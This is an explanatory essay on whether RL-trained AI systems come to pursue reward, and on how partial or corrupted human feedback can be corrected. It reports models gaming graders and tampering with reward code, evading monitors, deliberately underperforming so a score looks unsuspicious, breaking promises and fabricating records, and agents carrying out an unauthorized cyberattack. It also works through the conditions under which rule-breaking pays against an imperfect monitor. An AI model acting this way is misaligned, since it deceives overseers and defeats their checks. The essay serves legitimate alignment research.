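Lang and colleagues' theorem describes how the best-looking policy must go wrong when a better policy looks worse. It does not show that training ever reaches such a policy. The argument that partial feedback fails assumes this as its fifth premise, and researchers were arguing about it before they had much evidence.

### Do trained systems aim at reward?

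In an online debate in 2022, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that every feedback signal fails if a system optimizes hard enough against it. Developers who plan to fix a crude proxy such as human approval when it breaks down still depend on whatever they use to notice problems. Wentworth called this the real feedback signal, since the whole development process optimizes for it, and argued that it is a crude proxy too. People often can't tell when or where something went wrong, even in hindsight. He concluded that aligning a powerful optimizer must at some point rest on something other than feedback, but did not claim to have proved alignment impossible.

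Turner replied that maximizing feedback doesn't have to be safe, because the purpose of feedback is to change how the system thinks. Suppose a developer asks an AI whether it hates dogs, and it says yes, but when asked whether it admitted this, it says no. Penalizing the lie weakens whatever computation produced it. The AI might learn to be honest where a person would lie, or it might learn something stranger, but the process doesn't require it to care about penalties.

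Ramana Kumar, who had started the debate by collecting arguments on both sides, tried to reconstruct the dispute. In Kumar's version, the pessimist says that nobody has found a source of feedback that is safe to maximize. Turner answers, in Kumar's words, that AIs don't maximize their feedback, and may not even have an idea of where it comes from. The pessimist then asks what kind of thinking survives heavy selection for high feedback, and argues that training, if it works well enough, should produce a system that understands the evaluator and pursues high scores, because no other system would score better.

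Turner rejected that last step. People learn from rewards in their brains throughout their lives. They probably value those rewards to some extent but don't generally make them their overriding aim. The two sides moved closer on another point. Wentworth said the argument doesn't apply to a reward that developers use only to steer what happens inside the system. After they talked in person, Turner agreed that developers can't align an AI by watching whether it behaves well and adjusting its training unless they also have a theory for interpreting what they see.

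Turner's essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* compares training to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. An agent that cares about diamonds will try to make them, while one that cares about how many diamonds an evaluator expects from its plans will look for plans that the evaluator overrates. Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for any real evaluator facing a superintelligent agent. He agrees with the pessimists that a system searching for an evaluator's mistakes would find some, but disagrees that training has to produce such a system.

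These views lead to different predictions. If training produces systems that pursue high scores, such a system should act differently when its beliefs about its evaluator change, and it should look for loopholes it never met in training. On Turner's view, a system mostly repeats what training has reinforced. It could still exploit a loophole it found by chance, so an exploit alone doesn't settle the dispute.

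The behavioral selection model from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, allows for both possibilities. In this model, a pattern of thinking spreads to the extent that training reinforces the behaviour it causes, but its final share also depends on how likely it was at the start. This starting likelihood matters especially when outcomes look the same to the evaluator, because they earn the same reward. A toy model from the research group Geodesic illustrates what the group calls rich-get-richer dynamics, in which training can amplify whichever strategy a system started with.

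When an evaluator can't tell honest work from cheating, training can favour whichever the system already does more often. Suppose a system does a task honestly in 60% of attempts, cheats undetected in 10% and fails in 30%. Honest work and cheating each earn a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.7. In a common form of training, the push towards each strategy is its frequency multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the average. That is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for honest work and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for cheating, so training favours honest work. If the two frequencies were swapped, it would favour cheating.

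### From a robot hand to production training

Experiments on trained systems can establish three things that people often confuse. A system may have exploited a flaw, meaning it earned more reward than its work was worth. It may have misled the evaluator, meaning someone came to believe something false about the work. Or it may have sought reward as such, meaning its behaviour depends on what it believes the evaluator rewards.

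The simulated hand from 2017 exploited a flaw and misled people by moving between the viewer and the object so that it seemed to grasp the object. This is not evidence of reward-seeking, because the hand's controller learned about its viewers only through their choices, and nothing suggests that it represented them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found something similar with text in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether answers from a model were correct, and compared the results before and after the model went through ordinary RLHF. Although nobody had trained the model to mislead, its answers became more convincing but no more accurate. People approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and 18 points on programming problems. Someone with a week could have caught many of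 these errors, so the experiment is about evaluators who lack time as much as evaluators who lack information.

In the same year, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues published *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, the Anthropic experiment that led a Claude model step by step towards editing its own reward function. The early tasks rewarded flattery, and a later one let the model alter a checklist to say that it had finished work it hadn't done. Training on the easier loopholes made the model more likely to exploit the harder ones, and occasionally it rewrote its reward code, which none of the earlier tasks had taught. Retraining it not to exploit the early loopholes made this rewriting less frequent but didn't eliminate it. The result is some evidence that systems do more than repeat the particular tricks they were trained on, although the researchers designed the tasks to lead towards reward tampering.

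Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used coding tasks from the company's real training. Researchers told a model about ways to cheat, through documents or prompts, and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to sabotage code and fake good behaviour in tests, which nobody had rewarded. Safety training in ordinary chats made it behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable (called inoculation prompting) kept the cheating from leading to other bad behaviour. But according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), this method only partly solves the problem and can still have undesirable effects in new situations.

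Wentworth's worry about how developers notice problems also has some experimental support. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* found that language models in four controlled environments learned to act safely only when a situation looked like a test, to overclaim that their answers were correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to manipulate a score field they could access. In some cases the model's normal performance score held steady or rose while the shortcut became more common. A developer watching that score would have missed the problem, which the researchers noticed because they knew which shortcuts to look for.

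### When a right answer hides how the model got it

A grader that checks only the final answer can't distinguish an answer the model worked out from one it copied. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic with this kind of grader. Each question had four options and came with a suggestion, such as "Another person suggested D". The model earned reward only for choosing the right option, whether or not that option matched the suggestion.

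The researchers varied how often the suggestions were right, from 10% to 90% of the time. They ran 100 rounds of training, each with 16 new questions and eight responses per question. Then they tested the models on 512 questions, asking each one twice with a different wrong suggestion each time, and measured how far the model's answer moved with the suggestion. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in these tests.

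With four options, copying a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than guessing. Copying one that is right half the time is much better than guessing, though still worse than doing the sum. For a small model that is poor at arithmetic, copying is presumably the easier way to get more reward. The reward was accurate for every answer it graded, but it failed because a right answer looks the same whether the model copied or calculated it, and the two methods give different answers only when the suggestion is wrong.

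Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. If s says whether a response has some trait, and ω is the factor by which one training step changes that response's probability, then the change in how common the trait is equals

ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with the trait tend to gain probability. Suppose 40% of responses follow the suggestion, and a training step makes those responses 1.1 times as likely on average. The share rises to 44%, and the covariance is 0.04. A trait can therefore spread just because it tends to occur in responses that earn reward. Soubki and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 8,192 possible prompt-action pairs, where the reward depended on quality and not on the trait. The trait spread when it was associated with high quality and declined when it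 was associated with poor quality. It did not spread if no action had it to begin with.

This last result fits Turner's account, since training can only strengthen what the system already does at least occasionally. The equation holds for any change in the probabilities, as long as each response keeps its score for the trait, so a developer can't use it to predict which traits will go with reward. But it does mean that a system can come to exploit a flaw without aiming at reward or at anything else its designers would recognise as a goal.

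### Rules that a monitor only partly enforces

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing carried out an unauthorized cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. This seemed strange because the models apparently understood the safety instructions they violated. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) attributes the behavior to training incentives. An agent earns reward for completing its mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule.

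Let g be the extra reward from breaking the rule, F the penalty, and d the chance of being caught. If the monitor never penalizes an innocent agent, breaking the rule pays whenever

g > dF.

Suppose an agent earns 0.4 on average by following the rules and 1 by breaking them, minus a penalty of 5 if it is caught. Then g is 0.6, and breaking the rules earns more than following them if the chance of being caught is below 12%. An agent that the monitor catches 20% of the time does better to comply. If further training makes the agent better at evading the monitor, so that the chance falls to 5%, breaking the rules earns 0.75 on average, and the extra training has made the agent less safe. Baum argues that this teaches agents to treat rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want.

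A larger penalty would help only with violations that the monitor can sometimes distinguish from honest work.

Baum also expects separate safety training to be a weak remedy, because an agent that can distinguish it from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during safety training. An Anthropic experiment found roughly this split, according to the Astral Codex Ten post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026). Researchers trained a version of Claude, which they called "Hacker Opus", on the worst training environments they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated freely on tasks with a grader but behaved no worse than the regular model on other tasks. For example, it refused to help a user plan a terrorist attack and refused to escape to the open internet. But it would do such things if the researchers told it in a prompt that its work would be graded and made a grader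 clearly visible.

Hacker Opus may have wanted reward, but the experiment's results could also have come from signs of a grader setting off habits the model had learned around graders. To tell these explanations apart, you would have to keep the grader in place and change what the model believes the grader rewards.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe, because a model that optimises for its grader's approval and a model that optimises for what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

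The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, which described what the grader rewards without showing how any AI behaved. They couldn't just state the grader's preferences in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. In early trials, a model told about only one authority often assumed that the others agreed. If EU law called for a certain coding style, for example, the model inferred that OpenAI's leadership wanted it too. The final method therefore always gives two authorities conflicting preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, and another copy learns the reverse. If each copy writes code the way it learned the grader prefers, the grader has more influence than the users do.

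They tested the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time. It mostly did so on three harder sets of tasks too, but there the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. This may be because the unmodified model already favoured the grader.

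Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four stages of a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run targeted capabilities and included no safety training, so these were not the models that OpenAI released. At each stage they made 36 copies of the model, covering three points of coding style, six pairs of authorities and both directions of disagreement, and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's influence relative to each of the other authorities grew during training, while the balance between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. If later models had just been better at absorbing documents, every pair should have been affected, so that explanation is less likely. The trend was clear on some sets of tasks and weak or uncertain on others.

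Quotation marks don't matter much, so the researchers also tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it can finish the task only by using it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty |
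|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Compared with the other model, the late model was more dishonest when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. In one transcript, it recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. But it reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail an unfinished task, and it broke its promise without telling the user. The pattern was similar in a second task, which tempted the model to falsify figures in a regulatory report.

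This is the most direct evidence so far for the pessimist in Kumar's reconstruction. A fixed habit of lying or of finishing tasks does not easily explain the late model's behaviour, because changing its beliefs about the grader was enough to reverse it. The result also suggests why reward-seeking is so hard to notice under good supervision. A developer whose grader could recognise honesty and rewarded it would have seen an unusually honest model.

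The study also compared reward-seeking with exploiting flaws. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks with automatic tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift in coding style towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified model. In Kimi K2.5, it was only 15 points, against 2, so a model can exploit a flaw thoroughly while its other behaviour depends only a little on what graders prefer. However, the documents described OpenAI's grader, which may have less influence on a model from another company.

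### How far the result generalises

The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also changes the model it is meant to measure, and Højmark and colleagues did not check broadly for side effects. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

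The failed replication has at least two possible explanations. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a negative result on a new model might reflect a poor set-up. Or Olmo's training may not have made it seek reward. I think the result should make people reluctant to say that reinforcement learning generally produces reward-seekers, but it doesn't cast doubt on what happened to o3.

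One explanation for such differences is how varied the training was. A habit that works in one kind of task is reinforced only there, while working out what the grader rewards is reinforced almost everywhere. *Physics of RL* explores this in a toy model, where enough variety in training lets reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end even if it is very unlikely at the start. In the model, each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

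Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, makes such arguments more general. With its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, researchers can measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, which they had previously only argued about. The team tested the framework on models in several reinforcement-learning set-ups.

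*Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training favours reward-seeking. If so, developers could encourage reward-seeking when they try to correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson, because they usually do this by adding more varied tasks to show where the lesson fails. This works on a model that copies suggestions, because a few wrong suggestions expose it, but not on a model that correctly anticipates each new grader, because it earns full reward on every added task.

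Such a model might also be after something other than reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. A model that wanted to avoid being modified, for example, would also have reason to please its grader while the grader had power over it. Højmark and colleagues' method would count both this model and one that wanted reward itself as reward-seeking, though the difference between them would matter once the grader was gone.

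### Cheating in current models

Developers' reports describe cases where a model seems to have reasoned about what its evaluator would see. Højmark and colleagues cite one from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model's reasoning mentioned someone who might check its work, whereas the 2017 hand misled its viewers without any sign that it represented them at all.

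Written reasoning doesn't always show why a model acts as it does, so evidence from inside the network is also useful. Anthropic found internal signals in Claude Fable 5 that distinguished environments that were easy to cheat from those that were hard to cheat, and the distinction grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. At least some of its success in training therefore depended on representing the grader. Turner's account allows for this but does not require it.

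OpenAI looks for such behaviour with AI auditors that keep adjusting a task until something goes wrong. *How we measure alignment* (2026) reports that these audits caught models removing validation checks that blocked their progress and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. Both can make unfinished work look finished. Because the auditors search for failures, these cases don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

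Measured rates of cheating are now low in some models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) reports results from the security startup Gray Swan, which gave agents 25 scenarios with an opportunity to cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%. Models from several other developers, including Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, cheated more than 10% of the time. Gray Swan points out that agents meet such opportunities many times a day, so even a low rate adds up. If each occasion is independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities.

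These differences suggest that developers can do a good deal about cheating they know how to detect, but they don't show whether the best models cheat less or have learned to hide it better. Paul Christiano, who co-invented RLHF, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that penalizing cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

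Models that recognise a test might also behave better in it than they otherwise would. However, OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, perhaps because they misjudged what the tests were for. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use.

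## When partial feedback still determines what the evaluator wants

Ordinary RLHF treats an evaluator's choice as a judgement on what really happened. A learner that knew how little the evaluator had seen could treat the choice as evidence of what the evaluator wants. For example, if a user gives a thumbs-up to a log that shows no errors, the learner could conclude that the user likes working software rather than hidden errors. How much the learner can infer this way depends on what it knows about the gap between the feedback and the truth.

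### When the observed reward could be anything

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider a learner that knows nothing about this gap. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the learner observes. The corruption can differ from state to state. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that it observes the maximum reward there whatever the true reward is.

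The regret of a policy is the true reward it loses compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true rewards. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it could have in any environment that the learner can't rule out. Suppose that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that the learner can't rule out any true reward function or any corruption function. Then for every policy, starting state and length of time,

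worst-case regret of the policy ≥ ½ × worst-case regret of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which every true reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption changes so that the learner observes the same rewards. The learner therefore behaves the same way in both. Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes. Showering might be worth 1 per step and baking 0, or the other way round, and the sensor readings would be identical. A robot that always showers risks losing 1 per step. A robot that divides its time equally loses 0.5 per step in either environment, and no policy guarantees a smaller loss.

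Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because if the corruption can take any form, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. But limiting the number of corrupt states isn't enough. They constructed environments in which high rewards are common, the agent can move freely between n risky states, and at most two states are corrupt. An agent that maximizes observed reward can have a long-run regret of 1 − 1/n per step, which is 0.99 out of a possible 1 if there are 100 risky states. So can an agent that knows about the corruption and tries to maximize true reward. Once it has visited every state, it settles on the one with the most promising observed reward and can't check whether that reward is corrupt.

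### Learning about one state from another

These agents learn about a state's reward only while they are in that state, so the faulty reading in the shower is the robot's only evidence about showering. Everitt and colleagues call feedback "decoupled" if an agent can learn about one state's reward while in another. For instance, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is useful.

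They give an example with two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. At most one state is corrupt, meaning that the agent may receive false information while it is there. With ordinary rewards, the agent observes 0 in state A and 1 in state B. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, both 0 (if B is corrupt), or both 1 (if A is corrupt). With decoupled feedback, the agent hears about both rewards in each state, and both times it hears that A is worth 0 and B is worth 1. These rewards could only be wrong if both states were corrupt, so the agent can be sure they are correct.

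More generally, let q be the largest number of states that could be corrupt. If the agent can reach every state, it can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time as long as it can find out about each one from either

- a state that it knows to be safe, or
- more than 2q different states.

If at most two sources can be inaccurate, five are enough, because at least three of them must be accurate and agree. The average regret of an agent that uses this information to pursue true reward then falls towards zero.

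Ordinary reinforcement learning meets this condition only when there is no corruption. Feedback from a supervisor could meet it if the supervisor carefully evaluates past situations once the agent is back in the laboratory, because the laboratory can be a safe state. Everitt and colleagues think stories could meet it too, since an agent can read about almost any situation from almost anywhere.

However, the condition assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on which state the feedback is about. This is reasonable for a faulty sensor, but not for places that evaluators can't see. If nobody can see the corridor where the system hurts guards, people will be wrong about that corridor wherever the agent asks them, and a majority vote will repeat the mistake. Everitt and colleagues accept that errors of judgement probably need different assumptions.

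### Inferring values from uncertain beliefs

Lang and colleagues consider a learner that knows what the evaluator believes after each observation. The learner looks for returns that would lead someone with those beliefs to make the evaluator's choices. It sees everything that happens, so it can give different returns to two courses of events that look the same to the evaluator. This removes the assumption that reward depends only on what the evaluator observes.

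Suppose that each night at the vault has two stages. In the first, someone approaches, and a guard off camera is either hurt or unhurt. In the second, the camera shows whether the diamond is still there. The return is the sum of the two stages' rewards. The camera sometimes also shows a dropped baton, which the evaluator takes as a sign of a fight but doesn't otherwise care about. The table gives the evaluator's beliefs, with the true returns in the last row.

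| What the evaluator sees | Guard unhurt, diamond safe | Guard hurt, diamond safe | Guard unhurt, diamond gone | Guard hurt, diamond gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, no baton | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| No diamond, no baton | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Diamond and baton | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| **True return** | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

The three observations look worth 0.8, −0.2 and −0.8 to the evaluator, and we can infer the differences between these numbers from enough comparisons. When the diamond is in view, seeing a baton raises the evaluator's probability of an injury by 0.8 and lowers the value by 1.6, so an injury must lower the value by 2. The two observations without a baton differ in value by 1, and the evaluator's beliefs about them differ only on whether the diamond is there, so the diamond must be worth 1. We can therefore work out exactly how much the evaluator minds an injury, even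 though they have never seen a guard.

Now suppose that the floor is out of view, so the evaluator never sees a baton and only the first two rows remain. The evaluator would make the same choices if the four returns were 0, 8, −1 and 7, because

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 and 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 7 = −0.2.

With these returns, hurting a guard is worth 8. No number of comparisons can rule these returns out, and a system that pursued them would attack every guard it could.

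Lang and colleagues prove a theorem that covers both cases. Let B be the matrix of beliefs, like the first three rows of the table, and G the list of true returns. Multiplying B by G gives the value of each observation to the evaluator. Another list of returns, G̃, fits all of the evaluator's choices exactly when

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ meets two conditions. BG′ must be zero, so that adding G′ doesn't change how any observation looks. G′ must also be a list of returns that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The set of all such G′ is the ambiguity, written ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the matrix that adds up rewards into returns. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the evaluator's choices determine the return up to a constant, and therefore the best policy.

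When the floor is out of view, the ambiguity consists of all multiples of (−1, 9, −1, 9), which gives −1 to an unhurt guard and 9 to a hurt one. With the baton row included, B still turns some lists into zeros, such as (0, 0, 1, −9). But this list would make the penalty for an injury depend on whether the diamond was stolen, and separate rewards for the two stages can't do that, so the ambiguity vanishes.

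The requirement that rewards add up is often essential. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given course of events always produces the same observation, and at least two courses look alike, then BG′ is zero for some nonzero G′. Only restrictions on the possible returns can then remove the ambiguity.

The theorem also requires the learner to know what the evaluator observed, but Lang and colleagues extend it to a learner that knows only how likely each observation was. The feedback can still determine the return if the observations are noisy versions of the real events and the evaluator reasons by Bayes' rule without ruling anything out in advance. But some kinds of noise can leave the return ambiguous, for example when one outcome produces each observation exactly as often as a coin flip between two other outcomes would.

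### Trying it on a simulated evaluator

Lang and colleagues used the CUDA and NumPy installation tasks to test a learner that knows the evaluator's beliefs. Like ordinary RLHF, this belief-aware learner fits its rewards to the evaluator's choices, but it first uses B to work out how each course of events would look to the evaluator. The penalty r was 1 throughout.

| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Belief-aware learner | Best policy |
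|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Try, hide errors | Try, hide errors | Try, show errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Try, show errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Stop | Install, default log | Install, default log |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Install, verbose log | Install, default log | Install, default log |

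Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of the four cases, while the belief-aware learner found it in three. It failed in the fourth because a successful CUDA installation looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors. We can therefore learn only the average value of the two kinds of success from the evaluator's choices, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each kind is. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, the true return of 11 for each fits the feedback, but so does a return of 1 for success without the arrangement and 21 for success with it. An agent trained on the second pair of returns would hide errors.

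The CUDA case that went well had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. They also describe an example in which some returns that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does. A learner that models beliefs correctly still needs a sensible way to choose among the returns that fit the feedback, or to act cautiously while it can't.

The NumPy task has no ambiguity, because the learner can work out the missing return from other runs. A failed NumPy installation always appears in the log, and the evaluator values it 1 higher if Python is already installed, so installing Python must be worth 1. That is also the return for installing Python and then stopping. With 90% trust, a log that shows only Python looks worth 5.5. Stopping accounts for 0.1 × 1 of this, so a quiet success must be worth (5.5 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 6, the correct value.

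### When the belief model is slightly wrong

The learner in this experiment knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about beliefs do limited damage when the ambiguity vanishes. If the learner's version of B is wrong by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the returns it infers satisfy

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ‖G‖Q.

The double bars denote the size of a list of returns. Q depends on the evaluator's true beliefs and on how rewards add up, but not on the learner's mistake. The same bound applies to the error in the expected return of any policy, so a tiny mistake can't make a terrible policy look like the best one.

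But Q can be very large when the evidence that resolves the ambiguity is weak. In the vault example, the baton raised the evaluator's probability of an injury from 10% to 90%. If the learner thought it rose to only 85%, it would infer that an injury costs 1.6 / 0.75, or about 2.1, instead of 2. Now suppose the baton actually raises the probability from 10% to 15%, which lowers the observation's value by 0.1. A learner that thought it rose to 20% would infer a cost of only 1. If it thought the baton lowered the probability to 8%, it would infer that the evaluator wants guards to be hurt and values each injury at 5.

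If the evaluator were Lang and colleagues' ideal reasoner, who knows the system's policy, the learner wouldn't need to correct for the evaluator's beliefs. This evaluator would value an image of the diamond at 0 if tonight's system holds up pictures, and at 1 if it guards honestly. On average, each policy would then look exactly as good as it is. But the evaluator's beliefs would have to change every time training changed the policy, and anyone who could predict a system this well would already know what was wrong with it.

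### Beliefs about features

A learner can make the same kind of inference in Lang and Forré's version of the model, where evaluators have beliefs about features instead of whole histories. The true return is the degree to which each feature is really present, multiplied by how much the evaluator values that feature, summed over all features.

In one of Lang and Forré's examples, an evaluator cares about whether computer code is valid, whether it is simple, and whether it contains syntax errors or security vulnerabilities. The evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. The scores then carry no information about how much the evaluator minds vulnerabilities, so a learner might infer that the evaluator wants them. This changes if the evaluator also scores a fifth piece of code and notices a vulnerability in it. The evaluator still misses the first vulnerability,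 but a learner that knows this can work out how much the evaluator values each of the four features.

The general condition is that the features of every possible course of events are a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs about different observations. Evaluators therefore have to recognise each kind of problem at least some of the time, but not every instance of it. If no evaluator ever suspects that a catalyst might use up oxygen or sees a case where oxygen runs out, their feedback can't reveal how much they would mind.

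Knowing what people could plausibly want also helps. Lang and Forré describe a simulated hand that should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator watches from one side and can't always tell whether the hand is at the button or behind it. If the learner assumes that only presses matter and that the evaluator doesn't care whether the scene is mirrored, the evaluator's feedback determines the return. Without the second assumption, the learner can't rule out that the evaluator likes a misplaced press in one layout and dislikes it in the mirror image.

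The learner can use a belief model whose features differ from the evaluator's, as long as it can represent every combination of returns and feedback that the true model can. Lang and Forré call this covering the true model. If the covering model has no ambiguity, any values that reproduce the feedback also give the correct return. But a covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the true one, because it allows at least as many possibilities.

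Lang and Forré propose using a foundation model, such as a large language model, to build the covering model. The features would be its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes its input. This might work because researchers have found that weighted sums of activations often correspond to human concepts. In the simplest version, the learner gives the network only what the evaluator saw and fits a weighted sum of the activations to the evaluator's scores. It then gives the network the full record of what happened and applies the same weights.

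This is almost ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model is given only the evaluator's observations while it learns from the scores, and the full record afterwards. Suppose users give low ratings to reports that admit a failed test. The hope is that the same weights will also give a low score to an agent whose log contains a failed test that its report left out. This requires the network to represent a failure in much the same way whether the failure appears in a report or a log.

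The proposal is harder to carry out when evaluators misunderstand what they see, because the network that reads the observations needs to make the same mistakes. Lang and Forré suggest telling the network to interpret observations as a typical human evaluator would, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They call the assumption that this can be done their "most precarious" one, and they present no experiments. The theory also works best with numerical scores, because comparisons leave an unknown constant in the value of observations. In a real network, this might turn into errors that differ from one course of events to another.

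### Nobody knows what evaluators believe

Lang and colleagues acknowledge the objection that developers don't know the evaluator's belief model. The evaluator's choices alone can't reveal it. In the vault example, the baton lowered the value of an observation by 1.6. That drop fits an evaluator who thinks the baton raises the chance of an injury by 80 percentage points and values an injury at −2, but it also fits one who thinks the baton raises the chance by only 16 points and values an injury at −10.

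Developers could ask evaluators what they think happened as well as which outcome they prefer. That would be reasonable for a vault with four possible nights, but not for an agent that runs thousands of commands. Evaluators' beliefs would also change as they learned more about the system, so their answers would go out of date.

The objection is therefore strong against any attempt to recover people's values exactly, but weaker against correcting for what evaluators plainly couldn't see. A company that collects thumbs-up ratings usually knows which text was on the user's screen, even if it doesn't know how the user interpreted it. If evaluators understand what they see, the simplest version of Lang and Forré's proposal needs little more than that knowledge. A developer could test the proposal by planting in the log failures that the report doesn't mention.

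A harder problem is that knowing what the evaluator wants helps only if something other than the evaluator records what happened. Lang and Forré assume that the learned return function has access to the entire course of events, and accept that this may be unrealistic in complex environments. The assumption is plausible for software installation, because the computer can record every command and error. But if nothing records what happens to the guards, a learner that had learned exactly how much the evaluator minds injuries still couldn't tell which nights to penalise.

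## Inspections, later outcomes and opposed informants

If nothing records what happens to the guards, the vault's owner can send someone to look. Inspecting every night may cost too much, but inspections on a few random nights can be enough. The owner could also wait for hidden problems to appear, or question two witnesses who each have a reason to contradict the other. None of these methods requires more cameras or a system trained to report honestly on itself.

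### Paying for inspected nights

Let V be the true value of a night and p the chance that someone inspects it. Suppose the system gets a reward of V/p if there is an inspection and nothing otherwise. Its average reward is then

p × (V/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = V.

This is true of every night, including nights that look the same on camera. So the policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest true value. The argument about look-alike outcomes no longer applies, because the reward depends on what the inspector finds as well as on what the camera shows.

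The drawback is that random inspection makes the reward noisier. For a night worth V, it adds a variance of V²(1 − p)/p, which is 19V² when p is 5%. If every night is worth 1, the system receives a reward of 20 on about one night in twenty and nothing on the rest. To estimate the average to within a standard error of 0.1, the owner needs about 1,900 nights, about 95 of them with an inspection.

The owner can reduce the noise by giving a camera-based score b every night and adding a correction of (V − b)/p after an inspection. The average is still V, but the added variance is 19(V − b)², which is zero whenever the camera was right. Suppose b is 1 when the camera shows a diamond and 0 when it doesn't. A night with an accurate picture then gets the same score with or without an inspection. A night with a faked picture gets 1 without an inspection and 1 − 20 = −19 with one, for an average of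 0.

Those averages hold only over many nights. A system that starts faking pictures will do so 19 times, on average, before the first inspection, and training will reinforce the faking each time.

### How often to inspect

The owner doesn't need exact values just to make cheating unprofitable. Let g be what the system gains over honest work by cheating on a night without an inspection, and L what it loses if an inspector catches it. Cheating gains (1 − p)g − pL on average, so it doesn't pay if

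p > g / (g + L).

In the original vault example, the picture earned 0.99 and honest guarding earned 0.90, so g is 0.09. If the owner gives a reward of −1 for a night with a fake, L is 1.9 and inspecting more than 4.5% of nights is enough. This is Baum's condition for rule-breaking under a monitor, with the penalty F equal to g + L.

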